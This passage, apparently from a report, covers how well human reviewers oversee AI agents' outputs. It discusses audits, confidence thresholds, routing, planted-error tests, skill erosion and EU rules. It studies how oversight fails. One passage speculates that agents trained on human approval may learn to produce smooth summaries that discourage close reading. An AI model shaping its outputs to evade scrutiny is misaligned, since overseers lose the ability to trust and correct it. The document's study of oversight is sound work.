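A random audit gives some invoices a careful review whatever their confidence score. Suppose the company reviews the 80 invoices with the lowest scores and uses its other 20 reviews on invoices chosen at random from the remaining 920. If the 12 errors were spread evenly through the original 100, reviewers would find about 7.9 errors instead of 9.6. The loss should be smaller in practice, because the 20 invoices the company no longer selects by score had the highest scores in the original 100. If those 20 invoices contained only one error, reviewers would still find about nine.

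The audit finds few errors itself, but it can estimate how many pass unseen. If a share *q* of the unseen invoices are wrong, the chance that *n* random ones are all right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, at 95% confidence:

| Audited invoices, all found right | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
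| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of invoices audited.

One clean audit of 20 invoices therefore provides little reassurance. If 900 confident invoices contained eight errors, an audit of 20 would find none of them about 84% of the time. An audit of this size could still reveal a serious breakdown, because two errors among 20 would be very unlikely if the true error rate were below 1%.

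These bounds also assume that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only 80% of errors, 20 clean results rule out only error rates above about 17%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes more than 370 clean results. Auditors should therefore take more care than ordinary reviewers. They should reopen the original documents, and for high-stakes outputs a second person could repeat the check without seeing the first verdict. Seeding the sample with known errors can measure the auditor's catch rate.

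At 20 audits a week, the company would need 15 weeks to reach 300. It can pool the results only if the pipeline stays the same, and many organisations will change a model or prompt before then. After a major change, the company might audit heavily for a few weeks and then return to 20 a week.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a person or a stronger model. Raising the threshold usually makes the answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers. An organisation with enough labelled cases can use them to choose the threshold instead of assuming that the confidence scores are accurate.

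Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this to models that judge which of two texts is better. Their aim was to choose a threshold *λ* such that

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *α* is the largest acceptable rate of disagreement. The method starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the disagreements among the labelled cases above the threshold and calculates an upper bound on the true rate. It stops before the bound exceeds *α*.

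For example, suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. At one threshold, 200 labelled cases qualify and the model disagrees with people on 10 of them, or 5%. The upper bound, with 90% confidence, is about 7.6%, so the threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, 300 cases qualify and the model disagrees with people on 24 of them, or 8%. That rate is below the target, but the upper bound is 10.4%, so this threshold is not acceptable.

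The margin mattered in tests on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Jung and colleagues aimed for at least 85% agreement and repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data, each with 500 labelled cases. Accepting GPT-4's judgement whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of trials. Choosing the lowest confidence threshold that met the target on the labelled cases, without a margin, succeeded in 54.4%. The full method, which includes the margin, succeeded in 91.0%, in line with the 90% it was designed to achieve.

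The full method passes a case from a cheap model to a stronger one if the first is not confident enough, and abstains if none of the three models is. It covered 63.2% of the comparisons, and GPT-4, the most expensive model, handled only 17.5% of those. These models are old, but the way of choosing a threshold would work with newer ones.

The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample from the same population as the future ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by choosing the threshold with answers from one set of chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but coverage fell steeply as the target rose:

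| Target agreement with people | Comparisons the models could judge |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 31.8% |

This test changed the chatbots but kept the same kind of question. Moving a pipeline from heating surveys to legal contracts would be a much larger change, and the old threshold might fail badly.

A 90% target is also far below the 98.75% in the invoice example. To establish 98.75% with the same method, the company would need at least 184 labelled invoices above the threshold with no errors among them, and more if there were even one error. Many organisations don't have that many labelled cases, especially for a new kind of task.

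The guarantee covers agreement with people's preferences, and people can be wrong. If most reviewers would accept £8,200 as the cost for a house, a model that also accepted it would count as reliable. People disagreed more about the cases on which the models abstained, where an average of 81.5% chose the majority answer, compared with 90.2% for the cases the models judged. This suggests that the models recognised difficult cases, but also that the person who receives them will find them difficult.

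The guarantee applies only to the average over all accepted cases. A pipeline could be correct on 95% of its accepted reports overall but on only 60% of those that mix houses and flats. If the mixed reports matter, they need their own labelled cases and threshold.

Guarantees weaken further across several stages. If three stages each guarantee that at least 90% of their outputs are right, the combined guarantee is only 70%, because their errors might fall in different runs. Ding and colleagues mention methods that give guarantees for a whole pipeline, but point out that long research tasks routinely violate the methods' assumptions. They also cite evidence that abstention often fails when a model is most uncertain.

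### Sending work to whoever would do it better

Selective prediction takes account of how likely the model is to be right, but learning to defer also takes account of how well the person would do. Developers train a routing program on cases for which they have the right answer, the model's answer and a person's answer, so that it learns where the model does better and where the person does.

This means that *h* in the review rule varies from one output to the next. Suppose an agent has 95% confidence in both a price and a contract clause, and an error in either would cost $2,000. The manager catches 80% of wrong prices but only 10% of faulty clauses. On average, his review of the price prevents $80 of loss. His review of the clause prevents only $10 and costs $20, so the clause should go to a lawyer instead.

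This approach assumes that cases will stay similar and that people will keep performing as they did during training. The second assumption is doubtful, because reviewers may tire, lose practice or respond differently once the router sends them only hard cases. People also stop judging the cases that the router gives to the model, so the organisation gets no new evidence about how well reviewers would have done on those cases unless it sends them some at random.

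### Giving people a short list of options

A pipeline can also give the person several answers to choose from instead of one to approve. Conformal prediction can produce such a list with a guarantee. It uses labelled cases to find a cut-off that, say, 90% of the right answers score above. For a new case, it lists every answer that scores above the cut-off. If the new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, at least about 90% of the lists will contain the right answer. A long list suggests that the model is unsure.

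*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial. People made more accurate decisions with conformal prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that vary in length, than with fixed-length lists. Both kinds of list contained the right answer at the same promised rate, so the varying length seems to have helped.

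However, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that decision makers may care more about the losses from their decisions, or about what they can learn from a list's length, than about a guarantee of how often the list contains the right answer. A list that always included every option would satisfy any such guarantee without helping anyone decide.

Straitouri and colleagues applied a similar idea to a series of decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). Participants played a game in which they tried to save as much forest as possible from a spreading wildfire. The researchers had trained an AI agent to play alone, with a penalty for every patch of forest that caught fire. The system used this agent to narrow the options to a calibrated subset from which each player chose. According to Ding and colleagues, players with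 the narrowed options did better than either people or the agent alone.

This design has an advantage over approval because there is no single recommendation to accept by reflex. If the search agent had offered the housing manager both £12,500 for a house and £8,200 for a flat, he would have had to notice the difference to choose one. But a person can't choose an option that the system has left out. The wildfire agent had also trained in the same simulation the players used, which had a fixed list of possible moves and a clear score. A written report has no such list, so the method probably suits individual decisions within a pipeline better than finished reports. A person also still has to make every decision.

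### A large trial of routing in breast screening

The best evidence from practice comes from medicine. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. These radiologists could also use the software's findings while reading.

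*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The new procedure found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives stronger results from later work, with detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 and 44% less reading work. If work is measured by the number of readings, that saving means two radiologists read about 12 in every 100 examinations.

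The latest published analysis covers interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, and include cancers that the screening missed. Women screened with the new procedure had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could explain the reduction. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 6.7 percentage points higher with the new procedure, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who received a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

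These results show that a score can safely direct human attention in a large, real programme. They don't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, because the radiologists also saw the software's findings. That help may explain more of the extra cancers detected than the choice between one reader and two.

The software also made confident errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at examinations from Norway's screening programme. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some of these cancers may not have been visible yet, so a second reader would not necessarily have found them.

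A newer version of the software raised the first figure, for cancers that radiologists had found, to 93.5%, but the second, for cancers they had missed, stayed about the same, at 44.5%. An organisation that judged an upgrade only by the errors its reviewers had caught could easily overlook the lack of improvement on the others.

Other researchers have used the software to add a check. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. If the software gave a high enough risk score, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The added check saves no reading time, but it gives people a second chance to catch what they missed.

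Routing outputs by score is riskier in an agent pipeline than it was in MASAI. At least one radiologist read every MASAI examination, and the score determined only whether a second would. In a pipeline, the score often determines whether anyone reviews the output, and a confident error then gets no human check. The radiologists also looked at the original image, whereas a manager may see only a report that leaves out the relevant detail.

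The screening software only checks mammograms for cancer, and researchers can test it on many thousands of past cases with known results. An agent's tasks vary much more, so its confidence scores may be reliable for some tasks and useless for others. Missed cancers are also usually found eventually, so a screening programme can count them. A wrong budget may never be traced to the report that caused it, which makes random audits more important for agents than for mammograms.

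In the closest equivalent to MASAI, a person would check every output briefly and the riskiest ones a second time, more carefully. But the experiments on approval prompts suggest that the brief check might catch very little. Radiologists reading scans are specialists whose only task at that moment is to find cancer, while many people who approve an agent's work are trying to do something else.

### How often an agent should stop to ask

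The review rule treats each output separately, but in a long task the user also has to decide when to check during the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time needed to finish a task correctly. Each check takes time, but an unchecked error may spoil many later steps, which the user then has to search through and the agent has to redo.

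In the model, each step succeeds with probability *p*. The expected time for a stretch of steps between two checks is the time for the check, plus the time to find, correct and redo the first error, weighted by the chance that that error occurs at each step. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check for every possible starting point.

The answer depends heavily on how reliable each step is. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model places a check after nearly every step when *p* is 70% or lower. The number of checks falls rapidly once *p* passes 80%, and at 99% only the check at the end remains. If some steps are less reliable than others, the checks cluster around the less reliable ones. Checks also become rarer if each one takes longer, or if it is quicker to find errors and redo the work.

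In an experiment with 48 people, the model's schedule of checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with a single check at the end. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks in which the error occurred early. When the error occurred late, the extra checks made the task take about 4.5% longer.

These results depend on the model's strong assumptions that every output is clearly right or wrong, that an error makes all the following steps wrong, and that the user always recognises an error at a check. In an earlier study of eight people by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In the main experiment, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look carefully.

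The model also accounts only for time. At 99% reliability per step, about 15% of 16-step runs still contain an error. A single check at the end is efficient if the agent can redo the work, but it would come too late to stop a mistaken payment at step 5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and that some high-stakes actions always require a check, however reliable the agent seems.

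The model also assumes that people check equally well no matter how often the agent asks. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after many prompts than at the start. If each check makes people worse at later ones, the best schedule would probably reserve checks for the steps where an error would do the most damage.

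## Do these defences make people less careful, and how can that be tested?

These defences probably do make people less careful. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and a good checker makes errors rare for the person who reviews the work next. The pipeline can still be much safer than a person working alone, because a good checker removes more errors than the extra ones the person misses. To find out how careful its reviewers are, an organisation has to measure how many errors they catch, most simply by planting some. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main voluntary standards require it to do so.

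### When the person gets worse but the pipeline gets safer

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error. A person who reviews them all and catches half the errors lets 25 through. The organisation then adds a program that catches 80% of errors before she sees the outputs. Ten errors remain, so she now sees an error in one of every 100 outputs instead of one in 20. If her catch rate falls to 20%, she finds two of the ten, and eight get through.

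The pipeline lets through about a third as many errors as before, although the person now finds two errors instead of 25. Let *k* be the checker's catch rate, *h* the person's catch rate when she works alone, and *h′* her catch rate on the errors that the checker missed. The combination is worse than the person alone if

(1 − *k*) × (1 − *h′*) > 1 − *h*.

| Checker's catch rate | Person's catch rate on the remaining errors | Errors that get through |
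|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50% | 25 |
| 80% | 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 20% | 8 |
| 80% | 0% | 10 |
| 30% | 50% | 17.5 |
| 30% | 20% | 28 |

If the checker catches at least as large a share of errors as the person did alone, adding it can't increase the number that get through, even if she stops looking. A weaker checker can increase that number if she becomes less careful. For example, if she caught half the errors alone and the checker catches 30%, she has to find at least 29% of the remaining errors, or more will get through than before.

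The number of missed errors can also fall while the damage rises. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are slips that cost $100 each and ten are serious mistakes that cost $10,000 each. The program catches every slip and no serious mistake. Working alone, the person would have missed 20 slips and five serious mistakes, at a cost of $52,000. If she relaxes and catches only 20% of the ten mistakes that remain, she misses eight, which cost $80,000.

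A relaxed reviewer is also a poor backup when the checking program breaks. If a software update disables the program without anyone noticing, and her catch rate stays at 20%, 40 errors get through. The program would have to be broken more than half the time for the organisation to be worse off on average, but even one week without it could do serious harm.

But a lower catch rate doesn't prove that the person has become careless, because the errors that get past a program may also be harder for people to spot. In the earlier example of correlated misses, the manager caught half of all errors but only 20% of those that got past the program, with no change in his effort. To separate the two explanations, the organisation would have to give people the same errors with and without the program in place.

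### Rare errors are easier to miss

Much of the evidence on rarity comes from experiments in which people search images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for objects in cluttered displays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of the same problem. Some of these misses may have come from pressing a button too hastily, because people in another experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

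Haste is a less convincing explanation for misses by experts doing their normal jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the everyday work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group missed in everyday work.

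The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no other patients to deal with. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in real screening, which would make it harder to explain the gap by anything other than rarity. They could not run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half their real patients had cancer.

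Part of the effect may be a sensible reluctance to report anything doubtful, as in the vigilance experiments. That reluctance would also reduce false alarms. The false alarm rate was lower in everyday work (20% of normal cases, compared with 27%), although chance could explain the difference. A reviewer who knows a program has already checked a report may dismiss a doubtful figure for the same reason.

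Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give a different explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. The explanation affects the remedy because a break might help someone whose mind has wandered but won't change a considered judgement that the figure is probably fine.

The rarity of each kind of error may matter as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may have been hard to see for other reasons, but if rarity was the cause, a program that catches nearly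 all wrong unit costs could make people worse at noticing the few it misses, even if they still find plenty of spelling mistakes.

The people in these experiments searched pictures with no automated checker working ahead of them. The experiments therefore tested the effect of rarity, but not the effect of knowing that something else has already checked the work, which might make people relax further.

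### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience of people who know that someone else is checking. Many require two nurses to verify certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a classic comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The second nurse reduced errors by more than a quarter, but that amounted to about one error per 1,160 medicines, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. Double-checking also takes nurses' time and splits responsibility between two people, who may each rely on the other.

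Later reviews have not settled the question. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define independent double-checking or measure whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* makes a stronger claim, citing a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking is not effective. Weak studies can't establish that, because they could easily have missed a real benefit.

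*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital where staff reported four errors in seven months when one nurse checked medications, and five in the same months of the previous year when two nurses did. With so few errors, a large difference in either direction could go undetected. The counts also include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

A signed form doesn't show that two independent checks took place. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that the second nurse may work through the details separately or may simply confirm what the first one reads out. Nurses are less likely to follow the procedure when they are interrupted, have a heavy workload, have no colleague available or believe the check is unnecessary.

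*Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a simulation in which hospital staff had to find or avoid eight planted errors and hazards. The median participant found or avoided six, but did only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other steps.

These findings show that a rule requiring two checks can give much less protection than two full checks would, but they don't prove that people relax because a colleague is also checking. Two-person crews in the aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues also did no better than individuals. An agent pipeline can avoid one of the hospitals' problems, because software can hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded her own. It could also hide an automated checker's "pass" until the reviewer has decided, although she would still know that the checker exists.

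### Does supervising agents erode the skills it needs?

People who supervise agents can regain lost attention when the next interesting task arrives, but they may need months to rebuild a lost skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these supervisors are losing skills. Their central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators to AI. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own and relies on other people's studies.

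Those studies support parts of the claim. Some found that people treat fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers sometimes assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. These are risky shortcuts, but the findings don't show that the developers were more careful before they had agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that they could catch fewer errors.

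Experiments on learning provide stronger evidence. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library to work with or without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that those with AI were worse at understanding the library, reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average. Reviewers need these skills. But the experiments studied people who never acquired a skill, and experts who already have one may keep it for longer.

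Evidence that experts lose skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI for some examinations. Before the change, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI. This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

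Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's volume of submitted code nearly tripled. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed held steady at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of their earlier level. For changes that did show AI use, comments fell to 36%. Counting only completed reviews would have missed this decline. Reviewers may have commented less because they had too much to read, but AI-written code may also contain more routine lines that need no comment.

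Mitchell and colleagues go beyond this evidence and suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn, without anyone intending it, to produce smooth summaries that discourage close reading. Later reviewers would then be even less careful. Nobody has yet shown how strong this loop is in deployed agents.

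Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow as it unfolds, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. This is a good reason to doubt that people will adapt by themselves, but only measurements over months or years could show whether they do. No study that Mitchell and colleagues describe tracks how many errors the same people catch as they gain experience supervising agents.

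### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

Ordinary records contain too few known errors to measure a catch rate reliably. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 outputs includes only two defects, so missing one lowers the reviewer's measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Seeded errors solve this problem because the organisation can plant as many as it needs.

Airports have for years used Threat Image Projection, which inserts a false image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial. Many countries require the system, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard have to take remedial training.

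Planted errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the students received no feedback on those. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T, and circled it after each answer, the students found more of the ordinary targets and raised no more false alarms. This is encouraging because most other remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier ones, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and in that study they also increased false alarms.

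The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. In a second experiment with 160 students, the target could be a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os, and vice versa. A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people as they searched displays of 24 items. The planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets that people found from 68% to 76%. People's eyes went first to shapes that resembled the targets planted most often, but they did not search more thoroughly. When there was no target to find, they looked at about 17 items whether or not planted targets were in use.

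An organisation that plants only easy errors may therefore get a high catch rate that is a poor measure of how well its reviewers catch real ones, and may train them to look in the wrong places. Suppose the housing association tests its manager with unit costs of £82 and totals that don't add up. He might catch all of them and still approve the £8,200. A better test would include a believable price for the wrong type of dwelling, with the correct one still available in the survey.

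Errors that reviewers have missed before make good seeds. Evans and colleagues included some cancers that radiologists had missed at an earlier screening but that were visible in hindsight on the old images. An organisation can collect similar cases from complaints, corrections and random audits, and report a separate catch rate for each kind of error. The test still leaves out kinds of error that nobody has discovered.

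The number of seeds affects both the measurement and the reviewer. If she catches 35 of 50, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. In the example with 1,000 outputs, planting 40 errors after the program has run would bring the total she meets back to 50, which might restore some of the care she lost. But a catch rate measured during a month of heavy seeding would then overstate her catch rate in other months. The organisation should seed at a steady rate, or slowly enough that reviewers hardly notice.

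Seeding can also show directly whether a checker makes people less careful. The organisation would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the checker and plant the same errors in the outputs both groups review, after the checker has run so that it can't remove them. About 40 seeds per group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share of seeds caught from 50% to 20%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 per group. Both numbers should be higher if only a few people do the reviewing, because one careless reviewer can miss many seeds.

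Reviewers can raise their catch rate by rejecting almost everything, so the test should include correct outputs, just as Evans and colleagues included normal mammograms. The software must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees' performance. People who fear punishment for missing a planted error may put their effort into working out which outputs are tests.

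### Testing approvals for habit

A habituation test repeatedly plants errors to find out whether a reviewer has begun approving actions automatically. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes this test for banks' agents. The software occasionally proposes a harmless action that is wrong in some important respect, and intercepts it before it can take effect. The bank records whether the reviewer objected. The results could show, for example, that she caught 70% of the planted errors in her first month and 30% in her sixth.

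Hsu and colleagues would use the result to classify the agent. In their scheme, the bank can place an agent in a more closely supervised category if a person approves every important action and those approvals are substantive. If the logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, the agent moves to the category for agents that do the whole task themselves and ask for help only when uncertain. The bank would then have to judge its other safeguards on that basis, even if its settings still require approvals.

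The draft also recommends measuring how long people take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. These measures are easy to collect but as ambiguous as Claude Code's 97% approval rate. A reviewer may become faster because she has stopped reading or because she has learned where to look. Hsu and colleagues say that minimum acceptable results should be set before testing starts, but they don't propose a particular catch rate or report any trial of the method.

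### Testing what people understand

Someone may catch most of the planted errors in a contract or a program without understanding how it works as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test that understanding. They designed the audits for companies that build the most advanced AI models, where agents now write most of the code. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it before telling the team. The team must then attend a meeting at short notice and explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail.

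Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. Nobody has to know everything, as long as at least one person can explain each important part. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. The auditor looks for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it, because people could otherwise study just before the meeting.

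The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. If the result is a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its authority to release anything. A team that keeps postponing the meeting faces the same restrictions until the meeting takes place.

A company could not audit everything in this way, but it could detect a widespread problem with a modest sample. By the same arithmetic as for random audits of invoices, if 25% of all work would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 pieces.

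Nobody has yet piloted comprehension audits, and a team that can explain its work well might still overlook mistakes in it. A pilot could test this by comparing teams' audit grades with the share of planted errors they catch. Expecting an audit might itself make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

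Practice without AI is a simpler test for a single reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task themselves to keep the expertise they need to judge an agent's work. The housing manager could prepare one estimate in ten from the original sources before he sees the agents' version. If his estimates become slower or less accurate over the year, he is losing the skill. Each estimate also gives the association an independent figure to compare with the agents' result, which would have exposed the £8,200. None of the proposals establishes how much practice is enough, and an organisation that has cut staff because of its agents may struggle to find the time.

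### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

Two reviewers can provide an estimate of the missed errors without any planted ones. Suppose they separately check the same outputs. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If she also found half of all the errors, her 10 imply a total of about 20:

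total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate is rough when the counts are small. If only five errors had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would have been 24, with seven missed instead of four. Someone also has to confirm that every item on the lists is an error.

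The greater problem is that the method assumes the reviewers' misses are independent. If both tend to notice the same obvious errors, their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. Suppose neither reviewer could see ten further errors because the evidence was missing from the record. Their lists would not change, and the estimate would still be four missed errors when the real number was 14. The estimate is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a clear warning, provided the reviewers checked for the same kinds of errors. If one looked mainly at prices and the other mainly at contract terms, their lists would hardly overlap and the estimate would be too high.

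### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

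Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the flight-simulator experiments suggest that a warning is not enough. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification addresses a weakness of hospital double-checks, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many false matches the two people catch, although the Act does require providers to declare the AI system's accuracy.

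Other frameworks leave the same gap. Hsu and colleagues reviewed several of them and found that the risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets no metric or threshold for an agent's reliability. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 lets an auditor certify that an organisation has a sound system for managing AI, but not that any particular agent or reviewer performs well. When US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI.

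In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed requiring government agencies to show evidence that their planned form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. A measured catch rate could serve as that evidence, although Green did not propose a specific rate.

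None of these rules requires an organisation to know what share of errors its human reviewers catch. Airport security shows that such a requirement is practical, at least where threats are easy to define and a computer can insert them into an image. A similar rule for agents would have to specify what kinds of error to plant to test reviewers, because an organisation could meet almost any target by planting obvious ones.
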